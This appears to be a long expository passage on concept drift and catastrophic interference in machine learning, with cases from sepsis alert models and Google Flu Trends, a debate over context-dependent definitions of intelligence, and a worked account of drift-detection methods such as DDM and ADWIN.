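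They tested the program on objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The correct rule was first "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Accuracy dropped at each change and recovered as the program revised its description. When they gave it more than four times as much training on each rule, it recovered considerably more slowly.

STAGGER's use of running counts probably explains much of that. In a simple count, after 40 examples of an old rule, it takes 40 examples of the new one to make up half the record. After 160, it takes 160. More data therefore makes a model better while the rule stays fixed, but slower to adapt when the rule changes.

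STAGGER encountered sudden drift, in which one rule replaces another at a single moment. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. They also describe incremental drift, in which the rule changes through many intermediate versions, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new rules alternate for a while, as when a reader takes up a new topic but keeps going back to the old one. In recurring drift, an earlier rule returns, as often happens in fashion. A single abnormal reading is an outlier, and the system doesn't need to adapt to it.

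Incremental and gradual drift are easy to mix up. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied the gradual kind, which they model with a number α that falls from 1 to 0 during the change:

P_t(Y|X) = α × P_old(Y|X) + (1 − α) × P_new(Y|X)

At any moment, a share α of the examples still follows the old rule. This can happen when a measuring device starts to malfunction, at first only now and then. Two thermometers can both end up reading 3 degrees low in different ways. A worn one reads 1 degree low, then 2, then 3, so halfway through an engineer can correct it by adding 1.5 degrees. A faulty one at the halfway point is right half the time and 3 degrees low the other half, so no single correction works.

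In one experiment, Widmer and Kubat changed the rule to be predicted for objects with six yes-or-no attributes. The old rule was "the first two are both true". The new rule was "the third and fourth are both true, or the fifth and sixth are". They switched rules immediately or gradually over 50, 100 or 200 examples. Their program, FLORA2, learned from a window of recent examples. A slower change kept accuracy low for longer, but the program was usually accurate again soon after the change had finished.

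Part of that low accuracy was unavoidable. If each attribute is true half the time, the two rules disagree on about 47 per cent of objects. Halfway through the change, each rule applies to half the examples, so even a program that knew both rules would get about 23 per cent wrong. A dip in accuracy during gradual drift is therefore weak evidence that a model is adapting badly.

They also cycled through Schlimmer and Granger's three rules three times. When a rule came back, a version of the program that stored old descriptions usually recovered faster than one that had to learn the rule again. But it sometimes made mistakes because it reinstated an old description when the rule was new. Interference matters when drift is recurring, since a rule that is wrong in March may be worth keeping for December.

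No program can follow every kind of drift. Widmer and Kubat mention an extreme case in which the rule switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. They also cite Helmbold and Long's proof that, for two simple families of rules, no learner can keep its error rate below ε if successive rules disagree on more than about c × ε²/n of the inputs, where n is the number of input dimensions and c is a constant. Therefore, if a bank halves the error rate it will accept, the limit on the speed of drift falls to a quarter.

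### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a chemical batch spoils above 80 degrees, and the plant's new sensor reads 3 degrees low. A reading of 78 used to mean a sound batch and now means a spoiled one. The chemistry hasn't changed, but the model receives only the reading, and the relation between the reading and spoilage is different. This fits the definition of concept drift, and Gama and colleagues treat it as such.

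Retraining would correct for a sensor fault that began after training, but repairing the sensor is better, because a model that has learned to allow for the fault will be wrong as soon as someone fixes it. A fault that was present throughout training and has not changed since causes no drift, even though it makes the readings inaccurate. An example is a leaky rain gauge, mentioned by Schlimmer and Granger, that sometimes reads too low but never too high.

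If the sensor fails and reports only zeros, and zero never occurred during training, the definition doesn't determine whether concept drift has occurred, because P(Y|X = 0) had no earlier value to change from. We can only say that P(X) has changed.

**A provider that silently replaces its model.** Suppose a shop uses another company's language model to sort customers' emails into complaints and questions. One night the company installs a new version without telling anyone, and the sorting gets worse. The emails are the same and so are the right categories, so this isn't drift of any kind. The shop can check by resending old emails whose categories it knows. A change in the incoming emails can't affect the score on that fixed set, but a new model can. (Language models often vary their answers, so one run won't be enough.)

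Replacing the first model can still cause drift in other models that use its output. If the shop has trained a second model that takes the first one's "urgency score" as an input, a score of 7 may no longer mean what it used to. For the second model, the replacement has the same effect as the recalibrated sensor.

Concept drift affects a language model when facts change after its training. The European Union had 28 member countries until the United Kingdom left at the end of January 2020, which reduced the number to 27. A model trained only on text from before that date will answer "28" when asked for the current number. This is sudden concept drift, because the right answer to the same question changed on a single date. If the question specifies "in 2019", there is no drift, because the number for that year is fixed.

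A question about something that appeared after training, such as a person or product that didn't exist in 2019, is a new input rather than a case of drift, because it had no earlier right answer that could go out of date. A quiz on recent events will usually contain both these questions and ones whose answers have changed, so you can't tell from a low score how many of the errors come from drift. The low score doesn't suggest interference either, as long as the weights haven't changed.

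A model's predictions can change the outcomes it predicts. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with certain signs would develop it without early treatment, and a hospital's model raises an alert whenever the risk is above 15 per cent. Doctors respond to the alerts with early treatment, which prevents half the cases, so the hospital's records now show sepsis in 10 of every 100 such patients.

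If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the estimated risk falls to 10 per cent and the alerts stop. Without early treatment, the rate goes back to 20 per cent, so the next retraining turns the alerts on again and the cycle repeats. Each version correctly estimates the risk in the records it was trained on, but not the risk for the patients it is then used on.

P(Y|X) changes each time, so this meets the definition of concept drift. But retraining, the usual response to drift, keeps the cycle going. The hospital would do better to predict what would happen to patients without early treatment, though it can't observe that for the patients it treats.

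The halving in this example is invented, but there is some evidence that acting on sepsis alerts changes outcomes. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues of a system called TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the response may not account for all of that difference.

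### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu there was from people's Google searches. It became a standard warning about this kind of system after its estimates ran far above the official American ones in the winter of 2012–13. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani wrote about it in *The Parable of Google Flu* in 2014, and evaluated the 2013–14 season in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

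Concept drift is a natural explanation, and it could have happened in at least two ways. Healthy people may have searched for flu symptoms because of heavy news coverage of flu, or the search engine may have started suggesting flu-related searches more often. Either way, the same number of searches would correspond to fewer cases of flu, which is a change in P(Y|X). In the second case, Google itself would have caused the change, much as if it had replaced a sensor.

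However, estimates that are too high don't prove that anything drifted. Among a huge number of search terms, some will match several past winters by luck and then fail in the next one. In that case the relation never existed, so it can't have changed. Comparing the estimates with official figures shows only the size of the error, so separating these explanations requires knowing why people searched, or at least how and when the search engine changed.

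### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had actually increased. They aligned data from 24 hospitals in four health systems by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

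| Time | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right. Between the first and third rows of the table, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent while the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent.

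These figures can't show a change in P(Y|X), although people often describe this as a case of drift. If the model didn't change in those weeks, its alerts depended only on its inputs, so the rise in alerts shows that P(X) changed, but not how many of the patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations and that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share with an alert.

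If hospitals had lost only patients who never set off an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were in hospital.

Whether those alerts were wrong depends partly on how Y is defined. Many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. If Y means "bacterial sepsis", fever and fast breathing probably became less reliable signs of it once many patients had a virus, which would be concept drift. If Y includes organ damage from any infection, there may have been little drift. The hospital had good reason to pause the alerts in either case, because even accurate alerts burden short-staffed wards.

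The model also had problems largely unrelated to the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation in which it caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several possible reasons for its poor results. One, which would have been a fault from the first day, is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well in development partly by detecting their suspicion.

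### Measuring decay over several years

A better way to measure decay is to train a model on one period and test it on a much later one. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* did this for sepsis in intensive care, training a model on patients from 2008–2010 and testing it on patients from 2017–2019. It then calculated what the change would mean for 100 new patients, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, if staff acted on any predicted risk above 10 per cent.

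Compared with 2008–2010, the old model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the other 89. That is a moderate decline over most of a decade. The additional missed case lowers sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model catches) by about 9 percentage points, although one patient in 11 is only a rough figure.

Comparing the two periods doesn't show whether the model is outdated or the later patients are harder to predict. Harder cases can raise a model's error even when the rule hasn't changed, as when covariate shift doubled the toy detector's loss. A better comparison is with the model that the researchers trained on patients from 2017–2019. If it does well where the old one does badly, the later patients aren't just harder to predict. Even then, the cause could be a change in the disease, the treatment or the way staff fill in records.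 Any of these can change the relation that the model has to learn, and the accuracy figures look the same in each case.

The 2026 validation of Epic's model is larger, covering 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the original 2018 model with a version released in 2022. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 0.5 by chance. Across the four health systems, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

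Factors other than the old version's age could explain the gap. The new version is a different kind of model, and each health system had fine-tuned it on its own past patients. The old version had also done badly in earlier validations. Isolating the effect of age would require refitting the 2018 design to recent patients and comparing it with the original.

The same study shows how much location can matter, even when no time has passed. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the new model needed an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could, on the first day, see performance fall as much as it might after years of drift.

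A hospital that tracks only the share of correct alerts can also mistake label shift for a decline in the model. At the University of Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the new model flagged 60 per cent of them and 17 per cent of the others, so about 13 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If sepsis became half as common there and nothing else changed, that figure would drop to about 7 per cent, while sensitivity and AUROC would stay the same.

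## Whether ignoring context causes both failures

The updated Epic model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, which could suggest that a model has no skill of its own, only skill in a particular hospital. A more ambitious argument is that drift and interference both come from overlooking this. It has four premises:

1. Researchers treat intelligence as a capacity of the agent alone.
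2. They therefore train and score systems on pooled data, without the context that each example came from.
3. The right answer depends on context.
4. When the context changes, the learned rule becomes wrong, and refitting the model to the new context destroys the old rule.

No single writer seems to defend all four premises, so the argument is a composite. Barack and Jaegle describe the first as the standard view in AI and psychology, but think it is mistaken. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025), in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, criticise the practice in the second, pooling training data and scores. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, express the third mathematically. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) contains a version of the fourth, that updating a single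 model can cause interference by forcing incompatible patterns into one shared space.

### A single score for any agent

The clearest example of the first premise is a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn this into a score called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) × V(μ, π)

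Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The weight w(μ) halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that could generate the environment, so simpler environments count more. Adding up the weighted expected rewards over all environments gives each agent one number, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon).

Oldenburg and colleagues call the thinking behind such scores "intelligence realism". Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that people can rank systems by how closely each approximates it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, so they see no meaningful way to rank ants, people and language models.

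It is hard to see what evidence would settle this. A realist can accept that desert ants and people navigate differently and still maintain that both solve the same problem of planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist will reply that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

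Legg and Hutter's score treats intelligence as belonging to the agent, but it also takes context into account, because V depends on both the agent and the environment, and an environment can change over time. Suppose one environment alternates between ordinary weeks and holiday weeks, which have different patterns of fraud. A fraud detector that adapts to the switch will earn more reward there than one that doesn't. A researcher who took the definition literally would therefore work on adaptation from the start.

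Some recent definitions of intelligence include adapting to change. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), a system counts as intelligent only if it monitors whether its predictions still work as conditions change, and adjusts what it observes and does when they don't. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring both how well an agent handles the concepts it faces now and how well it adapts to a later set. A fraud detector that isn't updated after deployment would do badly by either definition.

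Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, are more critical. They describe research on artificial general intelligence as a search for principles that work independently of any predefined context, which fits the first premise well. But even they note that the agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme learns and adapts. They object that the environment can change only within fixed limits, and that this excludes environments containing other intelligent agents whose goals take shape during the interaction.

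The objection seems too strong. Leaving out how the environment responds to the agent would be a serious omission for a fraud detector, because thieves respond to what the bank blocks. But an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to the agent's actions, so it could contain thieves who switch methods whenever the detector catches them.

The weights are a bigger problem. Barack and Jaegle imagine two agents taking two tests. One agent scores 1.0 on the first test and 0 on the second, and the other scores 0.5 on both. The agents tie if the tests count equally. The first agent wins 0.8 to 0.5 if the first test gets 80 per cent of the weight, but loses 0.2 to 0.5 if that test gets 20 per cent.

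Barack and Jaegle think such a score still measures performance on one particular task, which is to do well on that collection of tests with those weights. A bank with a different mix of purchases can't tell from the score which agent would serve it better.

### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

Barack and Jaegle propose "extended intelligence" as an alternative. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that an agent and its context have this disposition together. Their analogy is a battery, a wire and a socket, which have the disposition to light a bulb only when all three are together.

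They adapt their main cases from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, Notto and Wotto all have Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Met, an art museum. He takes wrong turns but eventually gets there because the regular street grid limits where he can go. Notto makes the same trip much faster with a notebook that reminds him how to get around. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his way back to his car, because the woods have no grid. The three men have the same impairment, so the differences in how well they navigate come mostly from the notebook, the streets and the woods.

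Barack and Jaegle take seriously an objection they call the problem of external grounds. Notto might need the notebook to navigate without the notebook being part of whatever is intelligent, just as a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen without carbon dioxide being part of the plant.

They answer with a "specificity condition", under which a part of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if the task needs it and other types of task don't. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he would also need it to play tennis or solve maths problems, so oxygen isn't part of the system. The notebook is part of the system because it is specific to navigation.

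This condition doesn't quite work, because a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen but not to draw up water, which seems to make carbon dioxide part of the system after all. The condition has the opposite problem with language: people use language in so many types of task that the condition would probably leave it out, although Barack and Jaegle give it as an example of context. They accept that their conditions won't settle every case.

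Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report a related objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Some drugs temporarily paralyse patients but leave them conscious and able to think. Aizawa takes this as a reason to separate thinking from the exchanges with the world that support it. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi replied that such exceptional cases don't show that a person's surroundings are irrelevant to what their thoughts are about.

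Which view is right matters little for drift and interference. Notto navigates worse without the notebook, whether it was part of his intelligence or only something he relied on. A bank that moves its detector to a new country loses the same amount of money on either view. So the third premise doesn't depend on extended intelligence, and a realist can accept it too, since V varies with the environment.

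A more practical difficulty is deciding which changes count as a change of context. If every change did, Notto in the morning and Notto in the evening would be two different systems, and nobody could compare them. Barack and Jaegle use the analogy of fitting a straight line, y = mx + b. Moving along the line changes x and y, but changing m or b produces a different line. In the same way, some circumstances vary within a context and others define it, but Barack and Jaegle don't say which are which. For a fraud detector, we can at least test whether a circumstance matters by checking whether the fraud rate for the same kind of purchase differs with it.

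### Why engineers pool their data

According to the second premise, engineers pool data because they think of intelligence as the agent's own. A simpler explanation is that pooling makes the computation manageable. To fit a model, an engineer looks for the weights θ that make the observed data most probable. As Mundt and colleagues explain, that probability, p(x₁, x₂, …, x_N | θ), is very hard to calculate if every example can depend on every other. If the examples are i.i.d., it becomes a product with one factor per example, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

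log p(x₁, …, x_N | θ) = log p(x₁ | θ) + … + log p(x_N | θ)

A computer can then work through the examples one at a time or in small batches. The average loss on a test set has the same form and weights every example equally.

Engineers treat examples as independent even when they know they aren't. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, each observation affects the next. Mundt and colleagues note that engineers typically store some of the old observations and train on them as if they were an ordinary i.i.d. dataset.

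Pooling data does not require a theory of intelligence. An insurer does it when it averages its claims over several years. A convinced pluralist about intelligence who built a specialised detector for one bank would probably still shuffle data from different weeks together. Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' views of intelligence partly from methods such as combined benchmark scores, but people may also combine scores because a single number is easy to compare.

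The i.i.d. assumption doesn't require engineers to leave out context, either. If the bank knows the context cᵢ of each purchase, each term in the sum becomes log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, cᵢ, θ), and the computer can add up the terms just as easily. Context is usually missing for other reasons, perhaps because nobody recorded it, the bank had to delete it, or nobody realised that it mattered.

Mundt and colleagues are right that equal-weight averages can hide groups for which a system works badly. A belief in general intelligence may make people more comfortable with those averages, but giving up that belief would not change which variables a bank has in its data.

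### A hidden context in numbers

Lesort and colleagues represent the current state of the data by a hidden variable, C. Within a context c, examples are drawn i.i.d. from P(X,Y|C=c), and the distribution changes only when C does. One of their examples is a recommendation system whose users want different things in different moods. If the mood is unobserved, the same input can have different right answers.

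The formula for the average that a model learns without C follows from two basic rules of probability. The first is to add up over every context the example might have come from:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y,c|X)

The second is to split each term in two:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) × P(c|X)

P(Y|X,c) is the rule within context c, and P(c|X) is the share of inputs with value X that come from that context. The average can therefore change when a rule or the shares change.

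Here is an invented example. Suppose 30 per cent of foreign purchases are fraudulent in ordinary weeks, but only 5 per cent in holiday weeks, when many honest customers travel. The detector knows that a purchase is foreign but not what kind of week it is. In the training data, 80 per cent of foreign purchases come from ordinary weeks and 20 per cent from holiday weeks, so the detector learns a fraud rate of 25 per cent:

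0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

Over the following months the mix reverses, and the correct average falls to 10 per cent:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

P(Y|X) has fallen by more than half, so this is concept drift, although neither rule has changed.

(The shares are shares of foreign purchases, not of weeks. Suppose there are 40 ordinary weeks with 100 foreign purchases each and 10 holiday weeks with 400 each. Both kinds of week then contribute 4,000 purchases and the average is 17.5 per cent, even though 80 per cent of the weeks are ordinary.)

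If the bank adds the kind of week to the detector's inputs, the detector can learn the 30 per cent and 5 per cent figures separately, and both stay correct whatever the mix of weeks. For this detector, the change is only a covariate shift. The same events can therefore be concept drift or covariate shift, depending on which columns the bank records.

Now suppose the bank refits the first detector on holiday weeks alone. Its estimate falls to 5 per cent, which is right until ordinary weeks return. The table gives the average logarithmic loss on foreign purchases:

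| Estimated fraud rate | Loss in holiday weeks | Loss in ordinary weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (trained on the 80/20 mix) | 0.343 | 0.617 |
| 5% (refitted on holiday weeks) | 0.199 | 0.935 |
| The right rate for each kind of week | 0.199 | 0.611 |

The original estimate was nearly as good as the right one in ordinary weeks. Refitting removes the excess loss in holiday weeks but adds a much larger one in ordinary weeks. The fourth premise fairly describes this example, in which a change of context makes the learned rule wrong and refitting destroys it. Other cases of drift and interference may work differently.

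### Whether missing context causes drift

Leaving out context isn't enough to cause drift. Suppose the detector has no data on whether a customer is under 25, fraud rates differ by age, and every day's purchases contain the same mix of ages. The detector's estimates are averages that are too high for one group and too low for the other. These errors are present from the first day and don't get worse.

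In the holiday example, whether there is drift depends on the period the bank looks at. The rate jumps between 30 and 5 per cent from week to week, but the yearly rate stays at 25 per cent as long as the mix stays the same. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* warns against confusing variation within a regime with a transition between regimes. A bank that looked only at yearly averages could easily mistake the holiday weeks for random noise.

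A context that isn't a separate input can also be recoverable from the other inputs. Suppose customers buy foreign ski passes only in holiday weeks. For these purchases, P(holiday week|X) is 1 whatever the overall mix of weeks, so the detector can learn the right fraud rate without the week as an input.

Large language models rely heavily on context of this kind. A prompt can include today's date, the user's job or a shop's returns policy, and the model can change its answer without updating its weights. This in-context learning makes the second premise less accurate for language models than for the fraud detector. Their developers pool text from many sources, but the text often contains clues about where and when it was written.

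According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025), in-context learning still depends on the properties of the training distribution, and models seem to have difficulty with new data or tasks that don't fit it. The prompt also has to contain the information the model needs. For example, a model can't apply a new returns policy if it is told only that the policy has changed.

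It is harder to decide whether missing context is *necessary* for drift. If the right answer to the same input changes, something outside the input must have changed, and that counts as context by definition. Lesort and colleagues similarly define context as a variable that determines the state of the data distribution, so every drift is a change of context. Missing context is then necessary for drift, but only because of how people have defined the terms.

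*Context-Aware Analytics in MOM Applications* (2014) turns this into a working rule for manufacturing operations management (MOM). In its example, what counts as a defective product depends on which welding robot is in use. Under the rule, if the concept drifts while the recorded context stays the same, the record must be incomplete, and engineers should extend it. The advice is sensible, but no observation could count against the rule, because any unexplained drift becomes evidence of another missing context.

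The claim is more interesting if it means that the bank could have prevented the drift by recording more information, but often it couldn't have. Recording the date of every gift-card purchase, for example, would formally eliminate drift, because each date occurs only once and so P(Y|X, date) can't change. But the detector would still have no examples from next month, and the old dates wouldn't help it predict that gangs were about to start using gift cards.

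Lesort and colleagues distinguish between a closed world, where the system eventually encounters every context, and an open-ended one, where new contexts may keep appearing. A robot exploring a building is in a closed world because it will eventually have visited every room, so recording the context can largely solve the problem, given enough examples from each room. Fraud detection is open-ended because thieves keep inventing new methods.

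A useful label may still capture only part of the context, as Lesort and colleagues point out about the task labels that researchers give to learning systems. The 5 per cent fraud rate in holiday weeks could be an average, with two-thirds of the purchases at seaside resorts, where the rate is 2 per cent, and one-third in cities, where it is 11 per cent. If customers start to prefer cities, the detector will drift again, even with holiday weeks labelled.

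### Whether missing context causes interference

Leaving out context isn't sufficient for interference either. Interference can't occur in a frozen model, however little context it receives. A model that keeps training on ordinary and holiday weeks shuffled together in constant proportions should also stay close to 25 per cent. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) similarly describes a learner whose predictions are stable when the data are i.i.d. and the training is well tuned, but abruptly become inconsistent with its earlier ones at the boundary between tasks.

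Missing context isn't necessary for catastrophic forgetting either. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot that 1 + 1 is 2, although the answer doesn't depend on anything outside the question. Their word-list network forgot the first list even though an extra input marked which list each question came from.

Mundt and colleagues attribute interference to gradient descent and overlapping representations, and adding the missing context to a network's inputs does not remove either one.

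The holiday example can also show this. Let the estimated fraud rate for foreign purchases be b + v·h, where h is 1 in holiday weeks and 0 in ordinary ones. The model first trains on ordinary weeks, which leaves b at 0.30 and v at zero. It then trains on holiday weeks, using squared error, until its estimate there reaches 5 per cent. Both weights contribute equally to that estimate, so each falls by 0.125, to b = 0.175 and v = −0.125. The estimate for ordinary weeks therefore drops from 30 to 17.5 per cent, halfway to the holiday estimate, even though the model received the context throughout.

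If the bank had first trained the model on both kinds of week shuffled together, the weights would have settled at b = 0.30 and v = −0.25, and both estimates would have been right. A later run of holiday weeks would then do little damage, because the average error would already be zero. Recording the context makes a good solution possible, but a model trained on one context at a time may not reach it.

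A single mistake about context therefore can't explain both failures, but missing context can make the loss of an old rule much harder to repair. For both the sums and the two-weight network, some set of weights could satisfy all the training examples. No set of weights can do this for a detector that doesn't receive the kind of week as an input, because it must give foreign purchases of the same kind the same estimate in ordinary and holiday weeks. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and holiday purchases would produce an estimate of 17.5 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds of week.

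The claim about incompatible patterns in *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* fits the detector well, but not the sums. New training removes something useful in both cases, so both can look like interference, but they have different remedies. A better training schedule can save the sums, while the detector needs another input or a separate model for each kind of week.

Jin (2026), in *Homeostatic Continual Learning*, comes closest to presenting the discovery of missing context as a cure for interference. In Jin's simulation, an agent has to choose how many servers to run in order to keep the response time at a target. It knows how many packets of data are arriving but hasn't learned that their size matters. When the size rises from 20 to 30, the agent's policy suddenly stops working. (At an arrival rate of 100, for example, the load rises from the full capacity of 20 servers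 to that of 30.)

The agent starts a new model in response. After the new conditions have occurred 30 times, it searches the other data for something that became abnormal when the policy failed, and identifies packet size. From then on, it uses packet size to choose between the two models. In the examples Jin shows, it meets the target when both sizes appear again.

The simulation doesn't show that finding the context prevented the forgetting. The agent set the old model aside as soon as its policy failed, before it had identified packet size as the relevant feature. Separate storage protected the old model, and the agent used the context to decide when to use that model. The test was also easy, with only one relevant feature to discover and no randomness in how packet size affects the response time. Jin adds that even an agent that knows the relevant context has to learn what to do when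 a feature it already tracks takes a value it hasn't encountered before.

Limited capacity is another cause of forgetting that better context might not remove. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that in a sufficiently complex environment, an agent with limited capacity will inevitably make some errors because it has forgotten something or failed to learn it. The paper measures forgetting by how much information about the future the agent loses when it updates, excluding anything it could recover from its latest observation. On that measure, losing information about the past does no harm if that information would not have helped predict the future.

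By that standard, nobody can tell how bad the refitted detector is from its weights alone. If foreign purchases now happen only in holiday weeks, the bank loses nothing when the detector forgets the 30 per cent rate. If ordinary weeks return in September, the detector will estimate a 5 per cent chance of fraud for purchases whose actual chance is 30 per cent.

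## Detecting drift and adapting to it

Nobody can observe P(Y|X) directly, so a bank has to infer drift either from its fraud model's errors, which it needs labels to measure, or from the purchases themselves, which it can track without labels.

### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). DDM monitors the error rate of a model that keeps learning. This rate should fall or level off while the distribution stays fixed, so a clear rise suggests that the distribution has changed.

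Let p be the share of cases the model has got wrong so far, and i the number of cases. The standard deviation of p, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two limits:

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Suppose the error rate reaches its minimum of 10 per cent after 1,000 cases. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1000), or about 0.95 percentage points, which puts the warning level at about 11.9 per cent and the drift level at about 12.8 per cent. DDM compares these levels with p + s, so the error rate itself only has to reach about 11.0 per cent for a warning and 11.9 per cent for drift.

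At the drift level, DDM trains a new model using only the cases since the warning. If the errors reach the warning level and then fall back, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Now suppose the error rate on new cases doubles to 20 per cent right after case 1,000. If errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after 106 more cases and the drift signal after 239. The new model therefore starts with the about 130 cases between the two, which is very few to learn to recognise something as rare as fraud.

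Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In one called SINE1, every label reverses when the rule changes. A neural network without detection learned from contradictory examples and ended up close to guessing, with a final error of 48.9 per cent. Detection cut this to 1.9 per cent. On CIRCLES, where the rule changes gradually, detection cut the network's error only from 23.3 to 22.5 per cent. A perceptron, a simple linear model, did slightly worse with detection on three of the eight datasets.

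They also tested DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, predicting whether the price was above or below its recent average. On the last day, a decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error of 18.7 per cent, one trained on only the last year had 12.5 per cent, and DDM had 10.4 per cent. But a day has only 48 records, so these figures correspond to nine, six and five mistakes. The last week is a better test because it has 336 records. DDM made about 67 mistakes that week, against 79 for the tree trained on everything.

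Nobody knows whether or when the electricity data drifted. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues raise the same doubt about other popular test sets, such as Forest Covertype and Nebraska Weather. They argue that some well-known "drift" datasets may contain only minor changes, while each label depends strongly on the labels just before it. A method that favours recent data can do well on such a dataset even if there is no drift.

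### Windows that adjust their own length

DDM averages errors over its whole record, so after a long stable period, new errors change the average slowly. STAGGER's running counts had a similar weakness. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed ADWIN, which lengthens or shortens its record according to the data.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. As new cases arrive, it splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part. If the error rates in the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it signals drift and drops the oldest cases. Otherwise the window grows.

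One version of the limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average:

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ sets how much risk of a false alarm the user accepts. The n inside the logarithm allows for the many possible splits. With δ = 0.002, the two methods respond as follows when the error rate jumps from 10 to 20 per cent:

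| Stable cases before the jump | DDM signals drift after | ADWIN signals drift after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 239 cases | about 4,200 cases |
| 10,000 | 640 cases | about 920 cases |
| 100,000 | 1,935 cases | about 970 cases |

ADWIN needs a long record to estimate the old error rate reliably, but that record isn't averaged into the new rate. Working versions usually use a tighter statistical bound and respond sooner. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that, for both methods, a looser detection threshold means faster detection but more false alarms.

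### Testing the inputs

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference batch from the training period, so it can run before labels arrive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, such as purchase amount. For every amount, it computes the share of purchases at or below that amount in each batch. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60 per cent of the old purchases cost €50 or less and 70 per cent of the new ones do, D is at least 0.10.

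With 1,000 purchases in each batch, D has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but with 100,000 in each, it only has to exceed about 0.0061. A large bank will therefore get alarms about shifts too small to matter.

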